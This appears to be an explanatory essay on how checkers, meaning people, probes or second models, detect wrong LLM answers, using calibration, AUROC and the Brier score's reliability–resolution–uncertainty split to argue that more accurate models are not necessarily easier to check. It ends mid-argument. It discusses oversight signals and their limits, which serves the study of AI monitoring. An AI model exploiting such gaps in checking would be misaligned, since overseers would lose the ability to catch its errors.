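# Why more accurate AI models need not be easier to check

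## What it means to check a model's answers

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. People use these models to answer factual questions, write software, summarise documents and, more recently, prove theorems. Some of the models' answers are wrong, and a wrong answer often reads as well as a right one. A model's error rate is the share of its answers that are wrong, or one minus its accuracy.

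A checker is the person, program or second model that tries to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The model answers so many questions that the checker has time to look closely at only some of them. The checker therefore has to flag the suspicious answers first and examine those.

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 mathematics problems it had given an unreleased model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). A day later it withdrew three, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had broken the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the two others relied on. Three withdrawals out of 722 don't establish a low error rate, because the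 number of errors people find depends on both how many there are and how likely a reader is to notice one.

### Three meanings of "easier to check"

Suppose a company replaces its model with a more accurate one. Someone who then calls the new model easier to check could mean any of these:

- Fewer errors slip through in total.
- A given error is likelier to be flagged. Pick any one wrong answer, and the checker has a better chance of spotting it than before.
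- Each error found costs less work, because the checker examines fewer answers for every mistake it turns up.

The total can improve while the other two stand still. Say the old model gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. The checker flags 100 answers for a closer look, 50 of these turn out to be wrong, and so 50 errors slip through. The new model gets only 20 answers in 1,000 wrong. The checker now flags 20, and 10 of these turn out to be wrong. Ten errors slip through instead of 50, which is a real gain. But any particular error still has a one in two chance of getting past the checker, and the checker still opens two answers for each error it finds. All of the improvement came from the model and none of it from the checking. (The example is also a kind one, since flags tend to become less trustworthy as errors get rarer.)

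The total number of errors that slip through also depends on how much people use the model. If they ask the new model five times as many questions, 50 errors slip through again. Use is growing like this in some places. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI already writes 75% or more of their new code. In the paper's analysis of leading open-source AI projects, code output rose while human review comments per line fell. So the interesting question about more accurate models is mostly whether each error becomes easier to detect, and how much effort that takes.

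### Confidence and calibration

Many checkers give each answer a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that is read as the probability that the answer is right. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the observed frequencies, so 70% of the answers given a confidence of 0.7 should be right. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an email filter, where 70% of the messages assigned a 70% chance of being spam should be spam.

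Nobody can judge calibration from a single answer. The survey quotes the UK Met Office's explanation that an 80% forecast of rain wasn't wrong just because your garden stayed dry, but that over a long run of days with that forecast, it should rain on about 80% of them. The survey also reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Fifteen of them gave a 40 to 49% chance of rain, and it rained after 8 of those, or 53%. Those forecasts were slightly too low, although with only 15 cases the difference could easily be luck.

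Here is a made-up model that has answered twenty questions, with a confidence of 0.9, 0.6 or 0.4 on each.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| All | 20 | 14 | 6 | 70% |

The model's confidence is perfectly calibrated on these answers. Since 14 of the 20 answers are right, a program that gave every answer a confidence of 0.7 would also be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help a checker choose which answers to open. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about constant confidence in general. A checker needs confidence values that differ between right and wrong answers, and calibration doesn't guarantee that.

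### Catch rate, false-alarm rate, yield and AUROC

Now let a checker flag every answer in the table with a confidence of 0.4. Three numbers describe how well it does.

- The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker flags. Here it flags 3 of the 6, so the catch rate is 50%. (Some papers use the name "true negative rate" for this.)
- The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that the checker flags: 2 of 14, or 14%.
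- The yield is the share of flagged answers that are in fact wrong: 3 of 5, or 60%.

The catch rate measures how likely a given error is to be flagged. The yield measures how much work it takes to find errors. At a yield of 60%, the checker opens five answers to find three errors.

If the checker also flags the answers at 0.6, it catches 5 of the 6 errors (83%), but the false-alarm rate rises to 5 in 14 (36%) and the yield falls to 50%. The checker catches more errors because it flags more answers, while the model and its confidence stay the same. A catch rate therefore tells you very little without the false-alarm rate.

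AUROC (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") gets around this by leaving the cut-off out. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The table allows 14 × 6 = 84 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 of them and the two tie in 21, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{54 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 21}{84} \approx 0.77.$$

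Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The program that attaches 0.7 to every answer produces only ties, so it scores 0.5 even though it is perfectly calibrated.

The reverse can happen as well: two signals can separate right from wrong about equally well and still differ in calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares two sources of confidence for a language model that forecasts events. One is the probability that the model writes down, and the other is a readout of its internal activity. Their AUROCs are almost identical, at 0.756 and 0.758. But the written probabilities run too high, and forecasts stated at 0.93 came true only 70% of the time, whereas the readout stays close to the observed frequencies throughout. (Scoring rules from weather forecasting grade both properties in one number.)

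Results from a real checker show why these measures should be kept separate. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave about 7,200 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small open model from Google, then showed the model its own answers and asked it, yes or no, whether each was correct. The model had answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. It confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so its catch rate was 32% and its false-alarm rate was 2%.

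Out of 1,000 answers, 245 would be wrong. The model would flag about 78 of these, along with about 15 correct ones, for a yield of roughly 84%. It would still miss two errors in three, so the yield alone makes it look like a much better checker than it is. Its AUROC is also fairly good, at 0.74 for the confidence it stated and 0.76 for the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers.

In the same experiment, when Kumaran and colleagues substituted wrong answers that Gemma hadn't produced, the model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and it did best when the substitutes were unrelated to the question. A catch rate therefore depends on the errors as well as the checker. If a better model stops making silly mistakes but still makes plausible ones, the same checker's catch rate can fall even though the checker hasn't got any worse.

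### How developers train the models

How far a confidence can be trusted depends partly on how developers trained the model behind it, and three terms come up constantly.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Its developers run a huge amount of writing through it and adjust it until it gives high probability to whichever token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. Nobody has trained it to be helpful, or even to answer questions rather than continue them.

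Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes later. People compare answers and mark the ones they prefer, and developers train the model to give similar answers. Developers often first train a separate model to predict these preferences, because collecting human judgments is slow and expensive. The answers people prefer are not always correct.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with an automatic test. The model attempts a problem, a program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and training reinforces whatever led to a pass. This works only for tasks that have such a test, so developers use it mostly for mathematics and programming.

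Human feedback is limited because at some point people can no longer tell which answer is better. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI work that people can't fully check unaided. Researchers have defined the problem in two ways. In 2016, Dario Amodei and co-authors stressed that people can give only a limited amount of oversight and have to use it well. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues stressed instead that the system may be better than its supervisors at most of the relevant skills. They also ran an early test on tasks where specialists succeed and unaided non-specialists fail. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the assistant alone.

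Other proposals give the weaker side more structure than a plain chat does. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several, including debate, in which models argue against each other in front of a judge, and self-critique, in which a model looks for faults in its own work. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers well before the content goes beyond expert understanding, and they know of no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production.

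### Kinds of checker

The checkers that need the least computation use the model itself. One can ask it to state its confidence along with its answer, which adds almost no computation, but Lin and colleagues note in their survey that the stated numbers tend to be high and round.

Token probabilities take almost as little work to use, for anyone with access to them. The model assigns a probability to each token as it writes, and a program can combine these into a score for the whole answer. But the score is for one particular wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, yet the probability is split between them, so each can get a low score even when the only uncertainty is about phrasing.

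Measuring agreement between repeated samples avoids the wording problem. The checker asks the model the same question, say, ten times, groups the answers by meaning, and uses the largest group's share as the confidence. This takes ten times as much compute as asking once, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

Researchers can check a model's answer without reading its output by using its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it runs. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether the answer is right. The probe takes very little extra computation, but it needs access to the model's activations, which companies often don't give to outsiders.

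A second model can check the answer without such access. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses the term "judge-based" for signals from an external model that estimates whether a program is reliable without running it. The paper also separates signals by timing, a distinction that applies beyond code. A signal that exists before the model has written anything may reflect a hard or ambiguous question, but it can't reflect a bug in the answer. People often combine checkers. For OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, a set of answers to research-level mathematics problems, the company passed proofs back and forth between its model and ChatGPT for verification, and for some problems people then picked the best of several attempts.

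When other checks fail, people usually have to check the answers themselves, and they are slow. After the first round of First Proof, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that the AI models taking part had together solved about eight of the problems and produced thousands of pages of garbage. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the bad proofs were hard to weed out because a model might cite a known result as stronger than it is, or make its crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation that a tired reader will skim.

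Lean, a proof assistant that dates from 2013, is a program that checks every step of a proof once someone has rewritten it as code. If the code compiles, readers no longer have to search the proof for mistakes such as sign errors. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

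One still has to check that the code proves the intended statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts the example as a well-formed statement, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it will compile. A subtler mistake could produce a true statement that isn't the intended one, and a proof of that would compile.

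About 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three that were withdrawn had none. Of the 290 results with code, Xena counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. One of these papers aims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4.

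## How a forecast score splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Weather forecasters had to grade probabilities long before language models existed. They wanted one number that covered both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. The score they chose can be split into measures of those two properties, plus a third quantity that depends only on the weather.

### Proper scoring rules

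A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known, so lower scores are better, though some authors flip the sign. Forecasters may start trying to improve their score instead of predicting the weather. Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, raised this concern in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He described forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect their score than whether it will rain.

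Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, and the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecast of 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A forecast of 1 gets no penalty if it rains and a penalty of 1 if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is only 0.30, and the forecaster does better by claiming certainty than by stating the probability they believe.

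Brier squared the distance, and that solves the problem. If the true probability is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 \;=\; p^2 - 2pq + q \;=\; (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster cannot affect $q(1-q)$. The other part, $(p-q)^2$, is zero if the forecaster states $q$ and positive otherwise. With a 70% chance of rain, the expected penalty is 0.21 for saying 0.7, 0.25 for saying 0.9, and 0.30 for saying 1.

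A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a higher one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit a 1956 paper by John McCarthy with the first clear statement of this idea. Counting how often a forecast falls on the wrong side of one half is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same penalty (*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, 2020).

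The other common strictly proper rule is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Its expected value is

$$-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p).$$

The derivative of this expression with respect to $p$ is $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero only at $p = q$. Since the curve bends upwards everywhere, the expression is smallest there.

The two rules differ most in how they treat extreme forecasts. If the forecaster who believes in a 70% chance says 0.99, the expected Brier penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.29, while the expected log penalty rises from 0.61 to 1.39. If the forecaster says 1, the expected log penalty is infinite. Silva Filho and colleagues note that neural networks are often trained on the log score, under the name cross-entropy. (Some developers also use the Brier score as a training reward for language models.)

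### Deriving the split

Consider a long run of forecasts, and write:

- $Y$ for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't;
- $S$ for the stated confidence;
- $C$ for the frequency of the event among all the occasions with that stated confidence;
- $m$ for the overall frequency of the event.

If it rains on 80% of the days when the forecaster says 0.9, then $S = 0.9$ and $C = 0.8$ on all those days. The Brier score is $E[(S-Y)^2]$, where $E$ means the average over all forecasts.

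Start with the days that share one stated value $s$, and call their frequency of rain $c$. The earlier calculation works again here with $c$ in place of the true probability, so the average penalty on these days is $(s-c)^2 + c(1-c)$. Averaging over all the stated values gives

$$E[(S-Y)^2] = E[(S-C)^2] + E[C(1-C)].$$

Now rewrite the last part. It equals $E[C] - E[C^2]$. The average of $C$ over all days is just the overall frequency $m$, and the variance of $C$ is $\mathrm{Var}(C) = E[C^2] - m^2$. So $E[C(1-C)] = m - m^2 - \mathrm{Var}(C)$, and

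$$E[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{E[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(C)}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{m(1-m)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster stated and how often the event happened when they stated that probability. The name is misleading because higher values are worse, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero.

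Resolution measures how much the event's frequency at each confidence level differs from its overall frequency. The formula subtracts resolution, so higher resolution gives a lower score, which is better. A forecaster has no resolution if it rains equally often on the days they give a 90% chance of rain and the days they give a 20% chance.

Uncertainty is the variance of the outcome. It is zero where it always rains or never rains, and it peaks at 0.25 where it rains half the time. Resolution can't exceed uncertainty, because $E[C(1-C)]$ can't be negative. The two are equal only if the outcome's frequency is exactly 0 or 1 at every confidence level.

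### Ten forecasts

Here are ten invented rain forecasts.

| Stated confidence (S) | Days | Days with rain | Frequency (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| All | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |

The Brier score comes straight from the definition. The five forecasts of 0.9 add up to 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85, and the five forecasts of 0.6 add up to 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40. The average over ten days is 0.225. The three terms are:

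- Reliability: ½ × (0.9 − 0.8)² + ½ × (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.025
- Resolution: ½ × (0.8 − 0.6)² + ½ × (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.040
- Uncertainty: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240

And 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.225, as it should be.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains these terms without variances, by comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts. On the same ten days, the original forecasts score 0.225, recalibrated forecasts (0.8 in place of 0.9 and 0.4 in place of 0.6) score 0.200, and a constant forecast of 0.6 scores 0.240. Uncertainty is the score of the constant forecast, resolution is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on it (0.040), and reliability is how much the forecaster loses by not recalibrating (0.025). The forecaster has some knowledge of the weather, but loses more than half of the possible improvement by overstating the chance of rain.

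In real data, a forecaster may never state the same number twice. Each confidence level then contains only one day, so its frequency is 0 or 1, and the formula gives the forecaster the highest possible resolution, even if they pick numbers at random. People therefore group similar forecasts into bins. But this treats slightly different forecasts as the same, so the three terms no longer add up exactly to the original score.

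The result also depends on how one estimates the frequencies. Siegert split the score of 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the one before. With five bins, reliability was 0.022 and resolution was 0.125. With a smooth curve fitted to the same forecasts, they were 0.010 and 0.113. I would not read much into a difference in resolution of 0.01 on a sample that small.

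Binning also makes the split inexact in studies of language models. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) sorts confidence values into ten equal bins. The three terms combine to within 0.001 of the Brier score for a probe, but they are off by 0.003 to 0.006 for the confidence that the models state in words, because very different stated values fall in the same bin.

Even so, the split shows differences that a calibration measure alone would hide. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three sources of confidence: the model's own statement, the consensus in its behaviour, and a signal from its internal activity. Their expected calibration errors (the average gap between confidence and observed frequency, over bins) are 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, with no statistically clear difference between the best and the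 worst. Yet behavioural consensus has more than double the resolution of stated confidence. The three signals cover somewhat different sets of questions, which may explain part of that gap.

### From Brier to Murphy, DeGroot and Fienberg

Brier's 1950 paper comes close to this split but doesn't contain it. He scored ten actual rain forecasts at 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. Brier added the squared differences between forecast and outcome for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones. Halving 0.42 gives 0.21, which equals 0.3 × 0.7, the uncertainty term. He also noted that the most useful forecasts were generally those near 0 or 1.

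Frederick Sanders split the score into two parts in 1963. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) equates his version with the expression halfway through the derivation above, $E[(S-C)^2] + E[C(1-C)]$. Allan Murphy published the three-part form in 1973, with a much longer proof that involved repeatedly solving quadratic equations.

In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) showed that every strictly proper score of a yes-or-no event splits into two parts. One measures calibration, and the other measures what they called refinement, which plays the same role as $E[C(1-C)]$.

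Later work suggested that calibration is rather weak evidence of skill. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the outcomes (recounted in Foster and Hart, 2026, *Proper Calibeating*). The method requires no knowledge of meteorology. A forecaster can't guarantee resolution in this way, because separating wet days from dry ones requires some information about which are which.

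### Bröcker's general form

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2009) extended the three-part split to every strictly proper score and to forecasts with more than two possible outcomes. The yes-or-no case is enough to show how the split works.

Let $L(p,q)$ be the expected penalty for stating $p$ when the true probability is $q$. Bröcker defines two quantities from it:

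$$H(q) = L(q,q), \qquad D(p,q) = L(p,q) - L(q,q).$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy, the penalty a forecaster still receives when they know $q$ and state it honestly. $D(p,q)$ is the divergence, the extra penalty for stating $p$ instead. Strict propriety means that $D$ is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise. For the Brier score, $H(q) = q(1-q)$ and $D(p,q) = (p-q)^2$, which are the two terms in the first calculation.

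Among the days with stated confidence $S$ and frequency $C$, the average penalty is $L(S,C) = H(C) + D(S,C)$. Averaging over all days gives the overall score, $E[H(C)] + E[D(S,C)]$.

To split $E[H(C)]$ further, imagine that the forecaster says $m$ every day. The expected penalty $L(m,q)$ is a straight line in $q$, so its average over all days is $L(m,m) = H(m)$. But on each group of days that penalty also equals $H(C) + D(m,C)$. Hence $E[H(C)] = H(m) - E[D(m,C)]$, and the score is

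$$\underbrace{H(m)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{E[D(m,C)]}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{E[D(S,C)]}_{\text{reliability}}.$$

For the ten rain forecasts, the log score splits into 0.673 (uncertainty) − 0.086 (resolution) + 0.063 (reliability) ≈ 0.65. These numbers aren't comparable with the Brier ones, but under both scores, poor calibration offsets much of the forecaster's resolution.

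*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) derives the same formula as one case of a broader family. Another formula in that family includes a term for grouping loss, the information lost when everything known about a case is reduced to a single confidence number.

### When one forecaster is better informed than another

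It seems obvious that a better-informed forecaster should have more resolution, but proving it requires a definition of "better informed" that doesn't refer to scores. DeGroot and Fienberg borrowed one from David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s on comparing experiments, and Bröcker built on their work.

Forecaster A is *sufficient* for forecaster B if someone who sees only A's forecasts could imitate B by adding randomness. The imitation must have the same statistical record as B, meaning that it gives each forecast as often as B does and rain follows that forecast as often as it does for B. It doesn't have to match B day by day.

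For example, suppose A is a recalibrated version of the forecaster above and says 0.8 on half the days and 0.4 on the other half. B hears A's forecasts over a bad telephone line and mistakes one number for the other a quarter of the time. When B hears "0.8", the frequency of rain is ¾ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.4 = 0.7. When B hears "0.4", it is ¼ × 0.8 + ¾ × 0.4 = 0.5. Anyone with A's forecasts and a source of random numbers can produce a record with the same statistics as B's, but nobody can recover A's forecasts from B's record.

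In this example, B's frequency is the average of A's frequencies over the days on which B hears the same thing. Bröcker writes that condition as $C_B = E[C_A \mid S_B]$ and proves from it that

$$\text{resolution of B} = \text{resolution of A} - E[D(C_B, C_A)].$$

Since a divergence is never negative, B can't have more resolution than A. For the Brier score, this follows from the rule that total variance equals the variance of the group averages plus the average variance within groups. A's resolution is 0.04 and B's is 0.01. The 0.03 gap is the average squared difference between their frequencies, ¾ × 0.1² + ¼ × 0.3².

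The theorem holds for every strictly proper score, but it has limits:

- **It covers resolution only.** A better-informed forecaster with bad calibration can still get a worse total score than a poorly informed one with good calibration.
- **Many pairs of forecasters can't be ranked.** Suppose it rains half the time. One forecaster says 0.8 or 0.2, equally often. Another says 0 or 1 on 30% of days and 0.5 on the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated. The first has the better Brier score (0.160 against 0.175), and the second has the better log score (0.485 against 0.500). Neither is sufficient for the other, so which one is better depends on the rule.
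- **A sufficient forecaster doesn't make the other one redundant.** Two forecasters with equally good but independent instruments can each imitate the other's record, yet a person who reads both forecasts knows more than a person who reads one. DeGroot and Fienberg therefore treat being sufficient for B and being sufficient for A and B together as separate conditions.

### Which outcome is the forecast about?

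So far the outcome has been rain, which doesn't depend on who forecasts it. With a language model, we can choose between two outcomes. One is the correct answer to the question, such as whether a statement is true or which of four options is correct. The other is whether the model's own answer is right.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests how well models judge their own answers. The model picks one of four options and gives the probability that its pick is right. A model that guesses at random and always gives 25% has perfect calibration and no resolution, and its Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. A model that is right half the time and always gives 50% also has perfect calibration and no resolution, but its score is 0.25. The second model gets a worse score even though it answers more questions correctly, because the correctness of its answers varies more.

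The difference is easy to see with two models and four yes-or-no questions.

| Question | True answer | Old model | Old model right? | New model | New model right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | No | No | 1 | No | 1 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 0 | Yes | 0 |

The true answers are the same for both models, so if each model states a probability of "yes", both are forecasting the same outcomes and the uncertainty term is 0.25 for each. If each model instead states its confidence that its own answer is correct, the outcomes are the entries in its correctness column. These are 1, 0, 1, 0 for the old model, with an uncertainty of 0.25, and 1, 1, 1, 0 for the new model, with an uncertainty of 0.1875.

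*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* therefore warns that its uncertainty terms are comparable only within one combination of model and dataset. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) objects similarly to comparing AUROCs across models, because each model gets different cases wrong and so the task of separating correct from incorrect answers differs between models.

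Bröcker's theorem compares forecasters of the same outcome, such as two checkers judging the same set of answers or two models forecasting the same rain. It doesn't apply to an old and a new model that each forecast their own correctness, even if the new one is better informed about every question, because the two models are forecasting different outcomes.

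## Why higher accuracy does not imply more detectable errors

The three-part split still applies separately to an old model and a new one. This is enough to show that a model can become more accurate and score better without its errors becoming easier to detect.

### The ceiling on resolution

The outcome throughout is whether the model's own answer is right. The argument then goes like this:

1. If the model's accuracy is $a$, the outcome is 1 with frequency $a$, so the uncertainty term is $a(1-a)$. It depends only on accuracy, as *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) points out.
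2. Above 50% accuracy, $a(1-a)$ falls as $a$ rises. It is 0.25 at 50%, 0.16 at 80%, 0.0475 at 95% and about 0.01 at 99%.
3. Resolution can't exceed uncertainty, so its ceiling falls too.
4. The Brier score of a calibrated model is uncertainty minus resolution. When accuracy rises, uncertainty shrinks, and the score can improve even if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

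Raw resolution is therefore a poor way to compare two models. Even flawless confidence gets a low figure when there are hardly any errors to separate out. Dividing by the ceiling corrects for this:

$$\text{relative resolution} = R = \frac{\text{resolution}}{a(1-a)}.$$

Relative resolution is the share of the variation in correctness that the confidence accounts for. It is 0 when right answers are equally common at every confidence level, and 1 when each level contains only right answers or only wrong ones. The Brier score becomes

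$$a(1-a)(1-R) + \text{reliability}.$$

A calibrated model that is 95% accurate but has no resolution scores 0.0475. A calibrated model that is 80% accurate needs a relative resolution above 0.70 to beat that. If its relative resolution is below 0.70, switching to the more accurate model improves the score but loses all the information about which answers to doubt.

Psychologists applied these ideas to people long before anyone applied them to language models. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed experiments in which subjects answered questions such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, then said how likely their answer was to be right. They wrote that the first term of Murphy's split reflects the ability to pick the correct answer in these experiments, and suggested calling it "knowledge". Yaniv, Yates and Smith (1991), in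 *Measures of discrimination skill in probabilistic judgment*, converted Murphy's resolution into a percentage of variance that the judge accounts for, with a correction for bias. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) defines a related statistic, which subtracts miscalibration from resolution and divides the difference by uncertainty. Under the Brier score, this statistic equals relative resolution when forecasts are calibrated.

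How much can accuracy alone move a score? Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, work out the case of a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$. Its Brier score is

$$a(1-q)^2 + (1-a)q^2 = q^2 + a(1-2q).$$

At $q = 0.95$, each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers the score by 0.009, even though the confidence hasn't changed. Expected calibration error also falls as accuracy rises, because it equals $q - a$ for an overconfident model of this kind.

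Yang and colleagues also found this in real models. The further apart two models were in accuracy, the further apart they tended to be in raw calibration error (a correlation of −0.67 over 40 comparisons). They then compared pairs of models with accuracy held equal, for instance by using only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The model with the lower raw calibration error often looked worse calibrated after this adjustment.

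### A thousand answers and 300 reviews

Suppose each model answers 1,000 questions. A reviewer has time to open 300 of the answers. He starts with the lowest-confidence answers, breaks ties at random, and fixes every error he sees.

**Model A** is 80% accurate. It gives 700 answers a confidence of 0.95 and 300 a confidence of 0.45. Both figures are calibrated, so 35 of the 700 and 165 of the 300 are wrong. The reviewer checks only the 300 low-confidence answers, fixing 165 errors and missing the 35 among the high-confidence answers.

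**Model B** is 95% accurate and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95, so its confidence scores don't help the reviewer find its 50 errors. He checks 300 answers at random, fixes about 15 errors and leaves about 35.

**Model C** is also 95% accurate, but it gives 900 answers a confidence of 0.99 and 100 answers a confidence of 0.59. There are 9 errors among the 900 and 41 among the 100. The reviewer checks the 100 first and fixes all 41 errors. He then checks 200 of the 900 and finds about 2 more, which leaves about 7.

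| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Brier score | 0.1075 | 0.0475 | 0.0331 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1600 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Resolution | 0.0525 | 0 | 0.0144 |
| Relative resolution | 0.33 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Errors before review | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Errors fixed in 300 reviews | 165 | 15 | 43 |
| Errors left | 35 | 35 | 7 |

Model B's Brier score is less than half of Model A's, yet the same number of errors gets past the reviewer. After 300 reviews, each model has 700 unopened answers with a 5% error rate and no differences in confidence among them, so opening more answers reduces the remaining errors equally for both models.

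If he stops earlier, Model B leaves far fewer errors. After 100 reviews, 145 errors remain in Model A's answers and 45 in Model B's. With no review, the figures are 200 and 50. Model B is therefore better for someone who can't check much. But the reviewer has no efficient way to check it. He has to open 20 answers for each error he finds, compared with fewer than two for Model A.

Accuracy doesn't make errors harder to find either. Model C is exactly as accurate as Model B, but the reviewer misses only a fifth as many of its errors.

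Model C's relative resolution is slightly lower than Model A's (0.30 against 0.33), even though the reviewer catches a larger share of C's errors (86% against 82.5%). This is partly because 300 reviews can catch a larger share of the errors when there are only 50 to find. The ranking also depends on the choice of score. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a version of relative resolution based on the log score, which divides the information that confidence carries about correctness by the entropy of correctness. On that measure A gets 0.31, B gets 0 and C gets 0.41, so C ranks above A. The two measures agree about Model B, but the difference between 0.33 and 0.30 is too small to support a conclusion about A and C.

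A less accurate model can also leave fewer errors undetected after review. Cacioli describes two hypothetical models. The first is right 80% of the time and states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The second is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence. Only the second is nearly perfectly calibrated. But given 1,000 answers from each model, the same reviewer finds all 200 of the first model's errors in his first 200 reviews and misses about 70 of the second model's 100 errors.

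### Shouldn't a better-informed model be easier to check?

Model B may look contrived, because real models become more accurate by gaining information, and a model with more information should be better able to tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Bröcker's theorem seems to support this, since a better-informed forecaster has at least as much resolution.

The theorem is correct, but it applies to forecasts of the true answer, whereas a reviewer needs a forecast of whether the model's answer is right. With yes/no questions, we can see exactly how the two forecasts differ.

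Suppose "yes" is correct half the time. Model 1 gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.8 on half the questions and 0.55 on the rest. It is calibrated, so it is right 67.5% of the time.

Model 2 has all of Model 1's information plus some more, and it always gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. When Model 1 gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the extra information changes it to 0.9 in seven cases out of eight and to 0.1 in the eighth. These average to 0.8, as they must if both models are calibrated. When Model 1 gives "yes" a probability of 0.55, it changes to 0.9 in nine cases out of sixteen and to 0.1 in the other seven. The cases where Model 1 gives "no" the higher probability work the same way. Model 1's forecasts are therefore averages of Model 2's, which is Bröcker's condition for Model 2 to be better informed.

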